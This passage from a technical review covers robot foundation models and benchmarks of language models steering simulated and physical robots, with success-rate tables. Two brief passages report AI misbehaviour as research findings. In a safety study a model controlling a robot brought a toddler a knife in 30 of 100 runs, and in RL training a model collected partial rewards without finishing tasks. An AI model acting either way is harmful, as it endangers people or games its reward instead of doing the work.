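π0.7, which appeared in April 2026, learns from much messier data than its predecessors, including failed attempts, robots' unsupervised runs and videos of people. A model that imitates failures will fail, so people label the recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the software asks for a quality of 5 and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues tested the idea on folding laundry by adding progressively worse recordings to the training data. With labels, the model kept improving. Without them, it could get worse.

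On tasks in its training data, π0.7 often succeeds in more than 90% of attempts. It roughly matched specialist models given extra training on a single job, such as making espresso or building a box, and folded laundry faster than the laundry specialist did.

π0.7 can also receive a picture of the goal. A separate image generator draws what the cameras should show a few seconds from now, and the VLA works out how to get there. A world-action model does both jobs at once, and some of these models start from a video generator instead of a vision-language model. Video is plentiful, and recordings with robot commands are scarce. A network can learn from ordinary video how a cup moves when a hand pushes it, and once it has a picture of the next moment, finding the command that leads there is a much narrower problem. Ai and colleagues saw this in training, where π0.7 learned much faster when it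 had the goal image. The images were also critical in a test that asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when its demonstrations had only gone the other way. They show that predicted images can help a robot policy, but π0.7 is not itself a test of doing everything in one network.

The robotics company Generalist reports the highest success rates. Its GEN-1, also from April 2026, averaged 99% on tasks that included folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners, compared with 64% for its previous model. The robot folded 200 boxes in a row without help. Each result required about one hour of robot data for the task. Unlike the usual VLA, GEN-1 was not built on a vision-language model. The company trained it from scratch on half a million hours of recordings of people wearing low-cost sensors. Generalist says some of the tasks it tried fell short of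 99%. Its tests also measured how reliably the model repeats a job it was trained on, which is useful in a factory but gives little evidence of how well it handles variety.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, controls a whole humanoid, as Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. She mentions tying knots and sealing a ziplock bag among the delicate jobs that it can do. The company's own success rates, which Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects, show how unevenly:

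| Task for the humanoid | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Picking things up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Picking things up from a table | 68.4% |
| Picking things up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |

Unscrewing a light bulb and screwing one in take nearly the same turn of the hand. But screwing one in also requires aligning the threads, and a small misalignment makes the attempt fail.

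A smaller version runs on the robot's own computer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports its results on two kinds of robot that were included only in the final stage of training. As the hours of data per task grew, success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on one robot and from 24.4% to 75.6% on the other. The previous model reached only 6.7% and 33.3%. The document also lists tasks unlike the training data as a known weakness.

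NVIDIA's contribution to the field includes GR00T N1, a 2025 model for humanoids that, like π0, generates its movements by flow matching.

### Learning from a single demonstration

Until recently, a robot model needed new recordings and another round of training to learn a new task. In August 2026, two companies reported that a robot model could learn a task from one example in its prompt.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes ten short tasks, including opening jars, pulling zips and taking money out of a wallet. The model received one 3-to-12-second recording of each task, including the movements, then tried the task with its weights unchanged. It succeeded 59% of the time on average. After ten small weight updates using five minutes of data per task, it reached 83%. The company did not design the training to produce one-shot learning and isn't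 certain where the ability came from. Skills learned from the prompt are more brittle than those learned through further training.

Skild AI's *Introducing S1* describes a robot that works from an example video, which can show a person doing the job. The tasks last up to ten minutes and include potting a plant and cooking a pancake. For the plant, the robot began working on its own 11 minutes after the recording started.

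Skild AI also compared policies instructed in words with policies shown a demonstration, training both on the same data. With 100,000 hours of training data, the policy given words succeeded in 9% of the steps in unseen tasks, and the one given a demonstration in 66%. On familiar tasks the gap was moderate, and with only 1,000 hours of data the policy given words was ahead, by 53% to 43%. An instruction such as "flip the pancake" is enough for a robot that has flipped pancakes, but it leaves out nearly everything about the movement for one that hasn't. Because both sets of policies learned from the same robot data, the experiment compares ways of instructing a robot rather than kinds of training data.

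The 66% is a success rate per step, and when the robot failed a step, a person intervened so that the next one could begin. If steps succeeded independently at that rate, the robot would complete a ten-step job without help only 0.66¹⁰ ≈ 1.6% of the time. Further training also eventually gives better results than the single demonstration. The policy instructed in words reached 86% after 2,000 demonstrations of the new task, and Skild AI estimates that one example in the prompt is worth about 380 of them.

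### When the scene changes

The companies' figures give little information about how VLAs perform when a camera moves or a different object lies on the table. Researchers have tested such changes on variants of LIBERO, the simulated household tasks mentioned earlier. Leading VLAs succeed in more than 90% of attempts under LIBERO's standard conditions.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the wording of the instructions and the surroundings, and found that success rates fell to 0.0%. The models still made the same grasping motion when an irrelevant item replaced the target, and some output the same movements when the instruction was gibberish. They had apparently memorised sequences of movements for scenes they recognised, so their scores of over 90% on the unmodified tasks were poor evidence that they could carry out an instruction.

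*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varied seven things separately. OpenVLA-OFT in the table below is a later version of OpenVLA that outputs chunks of continuous movements.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8% | 56.4% |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5% | 31.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% |
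| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% |
| Arrangement of objects | 28.5% | 74.2% |
| All changes together, on average | 15.6% | 69.6% |

The better model performed almost as well with a new background, but it failed two-thirds of the time when the arm started from an unfamiliar position. This weakness is odd by ordinary engineering standards, because the starting position should matter little to a program that computes a gripper pose and passes it to a path planner. The 79.5% success rate with reworded instructions is ambiguous, because rewording doesn't affect a model that ignores its instructions, as those in *LIBERO-PRO* seemed to.

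A low score in an altered scene can also mean that the policy was weak to begin with, so *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) measures how much each policy's score changes from its score in the unaltered scene.

These tests used small open models, and newer ones trained on far more data may be more robust. But Skild AI's tests in 2026 suggest that part of the problem remains. Its text-prompted VLA handled small shifts in object positions, but did much worse when the team substituted different objects or arranged the scene so that the robot had to do half its actions with the other arm. When the robot had to switch arms, the VLA's success rate fell by up to three times as much as that of the policy prompted with a video.

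### New objects, rooms and tasks

Since RT-2, these models have adapted most easily to new objects, provided that the robot can handle them with a movement it has already learned. New rooms are the next easiest. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions, such as to tidy objects or wipe up a spill. It followed the instructions much more often than π0.5 did.

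New tasks are harder, and π0.7 succeeded in roughly 60–80% of attempts at tasks it had not trained on, or had not trained on with that robot. The most striking case was folding T-shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, which it managed in 80% of attempts. All its laundry data came from smaller, lighter robots, and the large arms had to grip the cloth from a different angle. Ten experienced operators, who knew the task from the small robots and were trying it on the large ones for the first time, succeeded in 80.6% of attempts.

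A companion article to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a longer task, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. When told only to do the task, the robot got partway after a few false starts but didn't finish. It did much better when a person gave it spoken instructions one step at a time. The team then used those instructions to train a planner that issued them automatically, and the robot did about as well with the planner as it had with the person. It learned the new task from words, without new recordings of movement, but only by putting in order actions it had already learned in its robot training.

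Variety in the robot data seems to matter more than quantity. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of the data and retrained the model, its success on new short tasks dropped sharply. Removing a random fifth reduced success much less.

It is hard to establish how new these tasks were. The team searched the training data for air fryers and eventually found two episodes in which a robot pushed a basket into one or moved it aside, along with some public recordings of another robot. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that a collection this large may contain related skills that nobody knows about. Some of the 60–80% may therefore come from tasks that were less new to the model than the people who chose them assumed.

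## Training comparisons on what language pretraining adds to robot control

A VLA's success rate alone doesn't show how much of its skill came from robot recordings and how much from earlier training on web data. Researchers can come closer to separating the two by keeping the robot data fixed and changing the earlier training, which parts of the network are trained, or the form of the actions.

### Pretrained networks against random ones

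Google's RT-2 team trained a 5-billion-parameter version of its model on the same robot demonstrations in three ways, and tested the results with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. A network that started from random weights did so badly that the team didn't try this with the 55-billion-parameter version. Networks that started as pretrained vision-language models did better, and did best when the later training mixed the demonstrations with the original web data. Mixing in the web data helped at both sizes, which is consistent with the team's concern that a network trained further on demonstrations alone would forget what it learned in pretraining.

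The web data consisted largely of pictures with captions and questions, so the comparison shows the combined benefit of images and language. A network with random weights must also learn to process images from the robot's cameras alone, which may explain its failure better than the lack of language pretraining does. A test of language alone would keep the pretrained vision network and randomise only the language layers.

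Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, saw the same collapse when they trained from scratch for two simulated benchmarks. They then tested whether a better vision-language model makes a better robot policy by converting nine models into policies in the same way, with one camera view, the same training settings and less than 1% new parameters. Calvin, one of their benchmarks, requires chains of five tasks in a scene with unfamiliar colours. SimplerEnv uses simulation to test policies trained on real recordings. The table shows five of the nine models.

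| Pretrained model | Parameters (billions) | Calvin (tasks completed out of 5) | SimplerEnv | LIBERO, longest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| PaliGemma | 2.9 | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

Models that were better at answering questions about images also did better on Calvin, but there was no such relationship on the other two benchmarks. Larger models didn't reliably do better either. Each SimplerEnv figure comes from 96 attempts, so a ten-point gap there could be due to chance.

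*VLA Foundry* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion. In simulation, a VLA built on Qwen3-VL 2B did better than the project's own 1.7-billion-parameter model and beat an earlier in-house policy by more than 20 points. The report attributes the gains to the stronger, larger pretrained model. But it compares only a few models, which differ in both size and pretraining, so a comparison of nine models under identical conditions is better evidence on whether general ability predicts control.

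Zhang and colleagues traced the main weakness to vision. When they kept the vision part of Qwen2.5-VL 3B fixed during robot training, its Calvin score fell from 3.86 to 2.86, and PaliGemma's fell from 3.51 to 0.50. Fixing the table that converts words to numbers made almost no difference, but this is a weak test of language because the layers that process the words continued to learn. In a more informative experiment, they gave Qwen3-VL 4B extra practice at predicting real robots' commands, then trained it as a policy with its vision part fixed. The SimplerEnv score rose only from 27.6% to 28.0% when just the language layers had learned during the practice, but it rose to 45.7% when the vision part had learned too. Web training seems to teach a model to recognise a carrot but not to extract from the image the information needed to grip it.

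### Robots with a fixed list of jobs

Language pretraining matters much less when a robot never has to interpret a new instruction. *GAWM* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a world-action model with 77 million parameters and no language input. A code computed from each task's demonstrations identifies the task. The model's vision comes from DINOv3, a network trained on images without labels, and the rest of the model started from random weights. Besides choosing actions, the model predicts the features DINOv3 would extract from the camera images a moment later. This prediction provided some of the benefit usually expected from a large pretrained model. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks, removing it cut success from 90.7% to 18.8% when training time was short. After full training, the model reached 93.9%, above the published scores of policies with billions of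 parameters.

In a test on a physical robot, one arm had to take a particular bottle from a shelf of five and pass it to the other arm, which put it on the table. GAWM succeeded in 46 of 50 attempts, and a fine-tuned π0.5, which has 3.4 billion parameters, succeeded in 39. GAWM also responded in 9.3 milliseconds, compared with 63.8 for π0.5. Both models learned from roughly the same 340 demonstrations, but GAWM had earlier been trained on the simulated RoboTwin tasks and π0.5 on Physical Intelligence's much larger collection. The test used only the yellow bottle, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The result is good evidence that a robot can do a practised task about as well without any language training, but weak evidence that it does the task better. GAWM has codes for only four of the five bottles, so it could not act on a request for the fifth until someone recorded new demonstrations.

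LIBERO, too, is a fixed set of tasks. *CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) points to a policy with half a million parameters that replaces LIBERO's instructions with a list of 40 task numbers and still succeeds 95.8% of the time. Rewording the instructions is a harder test, which lowers the success rates of VLAs with 0.6 to 7.5 billion parameters by 22 to 52 points.

### When the robot stops listening

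Web pretraining should have made these VLAs good at recognising a reworded sentence, but Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that robot training can undo some of that benefit. The researchers, who work at Physical Intelligence, use π0 as their main example. Its action expert starts from random weights, and during training the corrections computed from the expert's errors, called gradients, also change the pretrained model. When asked to put a spoon in a bin, π0 picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

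Their remedy, knowledge insulation, blocks those corrections, and π0.7 does the same. The pretrained part still learns about movement from action tokens, and it continues to train on general image-and-text data.

Driess and colleagues tested the ingredients separately on physical robots. In one task, the robot had to put named household items in a drawer, in a place that wasn't in the training data. The insulated model did best. An otherwise identical version, in which corrections from the action expert could reach the pretrained part, had trouble following the instruction. Freezing the pretrained part, the simplest way to protect it, didn't work at all because web training alone hadn't given it the information the action expert needed. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to clear a table about as well.

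Training on general data preserved instruction following even without the block, consistent with RT-2's result. This training helped most when the robot had to pick up objects absent from its training. On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49 and a version that used only tokens scored 0.45, each with an uncertainty of 0.09, so the insulated model's advantage is doubtful. It also failed to follow some instructions. Driess and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations, in which the operator's next action can often be predicted from the scene.

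This is good evidence that robot training weakens the effect of language on movement. It is less clear that the models lose their knowledge of language, because the team measured whether the robot went for the requested object. A model could fail that test and still answer questions about spoons correctly.

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, measured how much an ordinary VLA relies on the image. They trained one on short movements with instructions such as "lower the object downward toward the target", then changed the image while keeping the instruction the same. Guessing between the two opposite directions would be correct half the time.

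| Image given with the instruction | Movement in the instructed direction |
|---|---|
| The matching one | 98% |
| Another image from the same scene | 66% |
| None | 63% |
| One from a movement in the opposite direction | 35% |

With the matching image, the model seems to understand "lower" perfectly. With a conflicting image, it usually goes the wrong way.

Arora and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the wording of an instruction from the parts of their policy that plan and move. A small text network turns the instruction into a code for the task, and those parts receive only the code. The researchers trained the text network on 27,222 rewordings written by a language model, with no new robot data. The policy succeeded in 81.1% of attempts with 4,092 other rewordings. On a matched subset, it succeeded 78.5% of the time, compared with 36.5% for SmolVLA, a VLA fine-tuned on the same rewordings.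 The robot succeeded 91.0% of the time when the text network chose the right code and 27.2% when it didn't. Most of the remaining failures therefore came from misunderstanding the instruction, and nearly all of the improvement came from text alone. But the policy covers just ten tasks in the same few simulated kitchens.

### Learning to act without seeing

*LA4VLA* tried another remedy, removing the images for part of the training. It cut 9,560 existing demonstrations into short pieces, each with one simple movement. A vision-language model proposed the cuts and described each piece, such as a move upwards or the closing of the gripper, and people removed the poor ones, leaving 33,116. The policy then had to produce the recorded movement from only the description and the robot's joint and gripper readings. This could teach it what "lift" or "rotate" means for an arm, though not where anything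 was.

All the policies were built on the same small vision-language model. After the first stage, each policy trained with images on 100 demonstrations per task for three tasks on a physical arm. The robot had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three places on a shelf, or put a drink in one of nine squares. The starting scene was the same for every target, so only the instruction showed which target was correct. Each policy made 20 attempts per task.

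| First stage of training | Button | Book | Drink | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 15% | 40% | 38.3% |
| The pieces with their images | 50% | 40% | 55% | 48.3% |
| The pieces without images | 85% | 65% | 95% | 81.7% |
| Both kinds mixed | 75% | 85% | 90% | 83.3% |

The two middle rows use the same recordings and differ only in the images. The gap between them is 20 successes in 60 attempts, too large to be luck. The advantage was much smaller in simulation. On MetaWorld, a set of simulated arm tasks, the success rate was 83.0% after training without images and 79.8% after training with them. On LIBERO, the rates were 95.3% and 94.4%. The physical tasks favoured the method because a policy that ignored the instruction could only guess.

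After the first stage, the policy moved in the instructed direction 99% of the time with no image, and 95% of the time when the joint readings came from a movement in the opposite direction. A policy can therefore learn to link words to movements without vision. But the first stage used tens of thousands of recorded robot movements, so the model wasn't text-only even though this stage had no pictures. This resembles the earlier case of engineers who type out grips as columns of numbers. The policy also needed images again before it could find a button.

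### Movements written as ordinary text

*Bridging Scale Discrepancies in Robotic Control via Language-Based Action Representations* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also used words to teach movement, but kept the images. The same numerical command can move one robot a long way and another only slightly, whereas "move left" means the same on both. The researchers trained a model to predict such phrases for recordings from many robots before it learned numerical commands, and report that it then adapted better to new tasks on two simulated benchmarks. The phrases don't specify how far to move, so the model still needed the numerical training.

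In *VLMs are Native Action Models*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also wrote the numbers as text and asked how much a general model could do before any robot training. They used Qwen-3.8-27B, a multimodal model whose training data may include robot recordings.

The model replies with a line of ten numbers. The first shows whether the task is finished, and the next four give a direction and a distance in centimetres. For example, a direction of (0.40, −0.10, 0.91) and a distance of 6 cm move the gripper about 5.5 cm forward, 2.4 cm along one sideways axis and 0.6 cm in the negative direction along the other. The last five numbers give an axis and an angle for turning the gripper, and how far to open it. Software draws the three axes on the wrist camera's image and reports the distance to the nearest surface ahead.

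Without demonstrations, the language model succeeded in 79.4% of attempts at six simple tasks on a physical arm, with 30 attempts at each. It closed a laptop every time but folded a towel only a third of the time. Four VLAs needed about 30 demonstrations per task to match its average, and with 50 they succeeded in 86% to 97% of attempts. When the team changed the objects' positions, angles and colours, the VLAs' success rates fell to between 26% and 40%, while the language model succeeded in 77.3% of attempts.

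Removing either the drawn axes or the distance reading cut success to zero on every task, and switching off the model's reasoning cut it to 11.7%. The model could therefore use information about direction and distance, but only when the measurements were supplied to it.

The model generally failed at harder tasks, such as hanging a cup on a peg or folding a T-shirt. Yi and colleagues then fine-tuned it on demonstrations, keeping the same text format. Its average over six harder tasks rose to about 67%, compared with 70% for π0-FAST, a VLA trained on a large collection of robot data before it was trained on the same tasks. Fine-tuning didn't improve towel folding.

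### Knowing what to do and knowing how

A comparison from the company Luma AI separates the two abilities more directly. In *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How*, Pikus, Saunders and colleagues (2026) connected Qwen 3.6 27B, an earlier model in the same family, to a two-armed robot. The model named objects, other software gave it their positions, and the model then chose where to move the grippers. It succeeded in only 8.3% of scenes on a version of the RoboLab benchmark.

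The team checked the plans and the movements separately. In 95% of scenes, the model identified the right objects, the right destination and the right order. But only 36% of its movement commands were correct. The robot couldn't reach 32% of the requested poses. Another 15% had the right aim but the wrong pose, such as a grasp that closed above the object, and 16% were pointless, such as carrying an empty gripper across the table.

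Pikus and colleagues then trained the model on 40 simple simulated tasks, mostly picking up, placing and stacking. It learned first from its own rare successes and then by trial and error, with small rewards for approaching, grasping and lifting. The reward for completing a task was more than five times the partial rewards combined, because otherwise the model collected partial rewards without finishing. The share of correct movement commands rose to 85%, and success on RoboLab rose to 74.0%, about the same as GPT-6 Astra's 72.2% with the same connections to the robot. On ten physical tasks, the trained model and Astra each succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts, but the trained model took about a third of the time and cost a seventeenth as much. Its training included no real robot data, but did include a great deal of simulated practice at moving.

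After training, the model's plans had the same objects, destination and order as before in more than 90% of scenes. This counts against the idea that robot training always weakens language ability. The result may differ from π0's because this model kept writing its commands as text and had no new module with random weights. The check covered only planning for these tasks, which is a small part of what a language model can do.

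Naming things and choosing among them seem to transfer best from language pretraining to robot control. RT-2 could move an apple to a printed number or a can to a picture of a heart, although no robot demonstration had taught it those symbols. It did more than three times as well on such requests as policies trained on the same robot data without a vision-language model. The transfer also depends on what the pretraining covered. RT-2's PaLM-E version did better than the larger PaLI-X version on requests that involved sums, which the team attributes to a pretraining mixture that gave PaLM-E more practice at mathematics. Ordinary robot training can still interfere with this transfer. In the Luma AI tests, the VLA MolmoAct2 put a Rubik's cube in a bowl three times out of three but failed every time it was asked to put the cube behind the bowl.

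The ability to sequence steps transfers to robot control if language is handled separately from movement. Arora and colleagues' policy completed both halves of two-step instructions in 48.8% of 160 attempts, though it had never seen a two-step demonstration. SmolVLA never completed even the first step in 80 attempts. Pikus and colleagues' model could pass a test tube from one gripper to the other in mid-air when the prompt described how, and it played a winning move in chess.

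The studies disagree most about movement. Yi and colleagues think the ability is already in the pretrained model and needs a suitable format, whereas Pikus and colleagues think it is mostly missing and has to come from practice. Their starting models are closely related and the same size, yet before any robot training, Yi and colleagues' model succeeded in 79.4% of physical attempts and Pikus and colleagues' in 16.7%. Part of the gap comes from the tasks, since pushing a drawer shut requires less precision than stacking. Part may come from the commands, since Yi and colleagues' model made small moves relative to the gripper and looked again after each one, while the other had to give positions in the coordinates of the whole workspace, and a third of the positions it gave were out of reach.

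## Simulation benchmarks of multimodal models that specify the movements

The success rates of the strongest general-purpose models vary between tests as widely as those of the models studied by Yi and colleagues and by Pikus and colleagues. In the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra completed 22% of attempts on one simulated benchmark, 44% on a second and 92% on a third. In all three, it specified the gripper's positions itself, without a lower-level learned policy.

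All the models in these tests are multimodal, so the scores don't show how much of their ability came from text.

### One general model against 40 robot policies

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 42 simulated tasks and 18 tasks for physical robots. The simulated tasks fall into five groups: generalization, precision, long sequences, memory, and open tasks, in which the robot has to work out what to do from words or a picture.

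In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash on all 42 tasks. At each turn, the model received the instruction, the positions of both grippers, and one picture each from a head camera and two wrist cameras. It replied with target values for any of 14 numbers, seven per arm. For example, it could set the right gripper's x to 0.40, y to −0.10 and z to 0.90, and leave the other 11 unchanged. The software rejected targets that the arm could not reach, carried out the rest, and returned new pictures. The team did not provide "pick" or "place" functions because they would have done part of the task for the model.

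An attempt ended after 100 replies, or earlier if the robot ran out of simulated steps. Long movements used more steps than small corrections.

Astra succeeded in 472 of 2,100 attempts, or 22.48%. DM0.5, the best of the 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard, averaged 19.34%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of attempts through the same interface, and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.92%, in a smaller test of 420 attempts. All three models could take in images and used the same software to turn targets into movement, so neither can explain Astra's lead over the other two.

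DeepSeek-Flash's 1.92% is almost certainly a multimodal model's score, and Zhang and colleagues' study has no text-only result. They don't say which version they used, but they sent the same three camera views to every model. DeepSeek had offered a Flash model that accepts images since August 2026. A newer version that also processes images came out on 9 September, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model. The similarly named DeepSeek-v4-flash in *SEAR* is text-only.

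The language models were also given a description of each task and of how the benchmark awards points, which the 40 policies were not. For the task of picking up a named object, the description said that the robot must lift it to a height of 10 cm. Zhang and colleagues took the policies' scores from the leaderboard and did not rerun the policies with this description, so it may account for part of Astra's 3.14-point lead. The description was not enough by itself, because GPT-5.5 also had it and nearly always failed.

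### Knowing the answer and making the movement

Astra's performance is uneven across the groups, which its average does not show. The last column gives the highest success rate that any of the 40 public policies reached in each group.

| Group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best public policy in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.50% | 10.95% | 17.00% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% | 20.42% |
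| Long sequences | 8.25% | 19.50% | 32.25% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% | 47.44% |
| Open | 31.00% | 2.08% | 4.42% |

DM0.5 beat Astra in three of the five task groups. The overall ranking depends on the open tasks, where every robot policy did badly. Without that group, DM0.5 would lead 23.7% to 20.4%.

Single tasks differ even more sharply:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best public policy |
|---|---|---|
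| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60.0% | 4.7% |
| Line up blocks | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Solve an equation | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Complete a set of mahjong tiles | 0.0% | 90.0% |
| Build a tower | 2.0% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| Play noughts and crosses | 0.0% | 58.7% |

In one recorded attempt at the mahjong task, Astra chose the tile that matched its opponent's, but it never completed the task in 50 attempts. While building a tower, it knocked over the existing blocks as it reached for the next one. Good reasoning and poor movement don't explain every result, though. Folding clothes takes a good deal of physical skill, and Astra scored 76.4 out of 100 with partial credit, compared with 57.5 for the best of the four strongest public policies.

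Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on another benchmark, RoboColiseum, in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*. They connected four models to the same simulated robots and gave partial credit for completed steps. The table compares the models' scores with the best score among the four leading robot policies they list.

| Group (score out of 100) | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 4 Argon | Best robot policy |
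|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 96.6 | 99.4 | 95.5 | 85.9 | 89.6 |
| Spatial reasoning | 82.5 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 69.4 | 74.4 |
| General manipulation | 46.7 | 45.9 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 66.1 |
| Robustness to changes | 79.3 | 80.4 | 70.4 | 73.4 | 86.5 |

In the instruction group, the robot mostly has to pick up the right object out of several, such as the block with a given number. Manipulation includes pouring, scooping popcorn and clearing a desk, and all four leading policies did better at it than any of the language models. (Argon ran with less reasoning than the other three because its replies were too slow at the higher setting.)

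Some VLAs coped badly with altered scenes on LIBERO, and the language models also did worse when their camera images were degraded. When Huang and colleagues introduced noise, lens obstructions and missing frames, Sol's score on the instruction tasks fell from 0.96 to 0.18, and Astra's fell from 0.99 to 0.68. A general-purpose model that has seen a vast range of pictures can still perform badly when image quality is poor.

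Multimodal models outscored VLAs on precision tasks in a newer RoboColiseum task set, reversing one of RoboDojo's findings. *RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on tasks such as putting a straw into a cup, dropping a coin through a slot and plugging in a network cable. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 33.0 out of 100 and Astra 23.6, while three VLAs, fine-tuned on 200 demonstrations per task, scored between 4.2 and 4.6. The choice of VLAs partly explains the reversal. One of them, π0.5, also did poorly on RoboDojo's precision tasks, with a partial-credit score of 12.4 against Astra's 12.7. DM0.5 and other leading policies beat Astra there, but none of them were in the newer test. The two kinds of system also worked under different limits, and Yin and colleagues warn against treating their scores as a controlled comparison.

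Both kinds of model failed most of the time. The ranking reversed again with multi-fingered hands, where π0.5 scored 16.8 and no language model scored above 5.2.

Models can also misperceive situations that they handle well in text. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, presented both as text and as a simulated robot to control. In text the models nearly always behaved well. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the figure is not a good estimate of how often this would happen in a home. But the results show that a model's good answer to a written description is poor evidence of how it will act when it relies on a camera.

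### Memory and long tasks

RoboMME tests whether a robot can use what it saw earlier. In some of its 16 tasks, containers cover coloured cubes and then change places, and the robot has to lift the right container. In others, it has to copy a movement from a video. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) had Astra specify every gripper position. Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 episodes (92.1%). The best policy on the benchmark's leaderboard, which was trained on RoboMME demonstrations, reached 60.8%.

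Human players had scored 90.5%, but they only picked skills from a list, and a planner with access to the exact state of the simulation carried them out. The comparison therefore means little for motor skill. Jedlicki and colleagues ran each episode once. They also adjusted their set-up on these same 800 episodes, so the result on new ones could be somewhat lower.

Two tasks account for 46 of the 63 failures. In one, the robot must press a button at the moment a sliding cube crosses a target for, say, the second time. Astra succeeded in 27 of 50 attempts. In the others, it pressed too late or touched the button by accident.

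*From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026) tested six models on LIBERO-10, ten of the longer household tasks in LIBERO, with 100 attempts per model at each of three levels of reasoning effort. Astra did best at 44%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 43%, a difference too small to be meaningful with this many attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 33%, and the small model GPT-6 Luna never succeeded. More reasoning usually helped, raising Astra from 28% to 44%, but Claude Opus 5 fell from 12% at medium effort to 6% at high.

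The models put two groceries in a basket in 50% to 58% of attempts. No model succeeded in any of 180 attempts at putting a mug on a plate and a pudding to the right of the plate, and the result was the same for setting two mugs on two plates. The VLAs that exceed 90% success on LIBERO were trained on its scenes.

### A humanoid and five practice runs

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis on 25 November 2026, describes a benchmark in which each model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model works as a coding agent that can write and run programs. For each of ten tasks, it gets five practice episodes in different scenes and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, starting each time from a copy of those files.

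| Model | Score out of 100, with partial credit | Full successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts at each of three tasks: playing the right melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart's load. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

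A program written during practice may be easier to reuse when the part is rigid and fits in only one way. Clothes, by contrast, change shape when a hand closes on them, and a dish has to come to rest between other things in a rack. This is a guess from the task descriptions, since the scores alone don't identify the cause. Contact alone doesn't explain the results, because fitting the part also involves contact.

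### Why one model scores 22% and 92%

The tasks themselves account for much of the variation, as the Galbot team's tests showed when Astra did well on RoboLab and badly on RoboDojo. The set-ups differ as well:

| Benchmark | What the model had to work with | Best result for a multimodal model |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | Three colour views, with pictures from the last two turns only; task description | 22.5% success (GPT-6 Astra) |
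| LIBERO-10 | Two colour views, with pictures from the last two turns only | 44% success (GPT-6 Astra) |
| RoboMME | Frames from the whole episode; exact camera positions | 92.1% success (GPT-6 Astra) |
| RoboColiseum, first four groups | Colour views, depth readings on request, details of the gripper's shape | 76.3 out of 100 with partial credit (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| AA-Robotics-Sim, the Artificial Analysis test | Head camera; notes and code from five practice runs | 61% success (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

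The amount of history a model can see probably matters most for memory tasks. RoboDojo's memory group and RoboMME both depend on earlier events, but Zhang and colleagues deleted older images from the prompt to save space, which left Astra with only its own notes and the earlier text. Astra scored 38.67% under this limit and 92.1% with a full record, though the tasks also differed.

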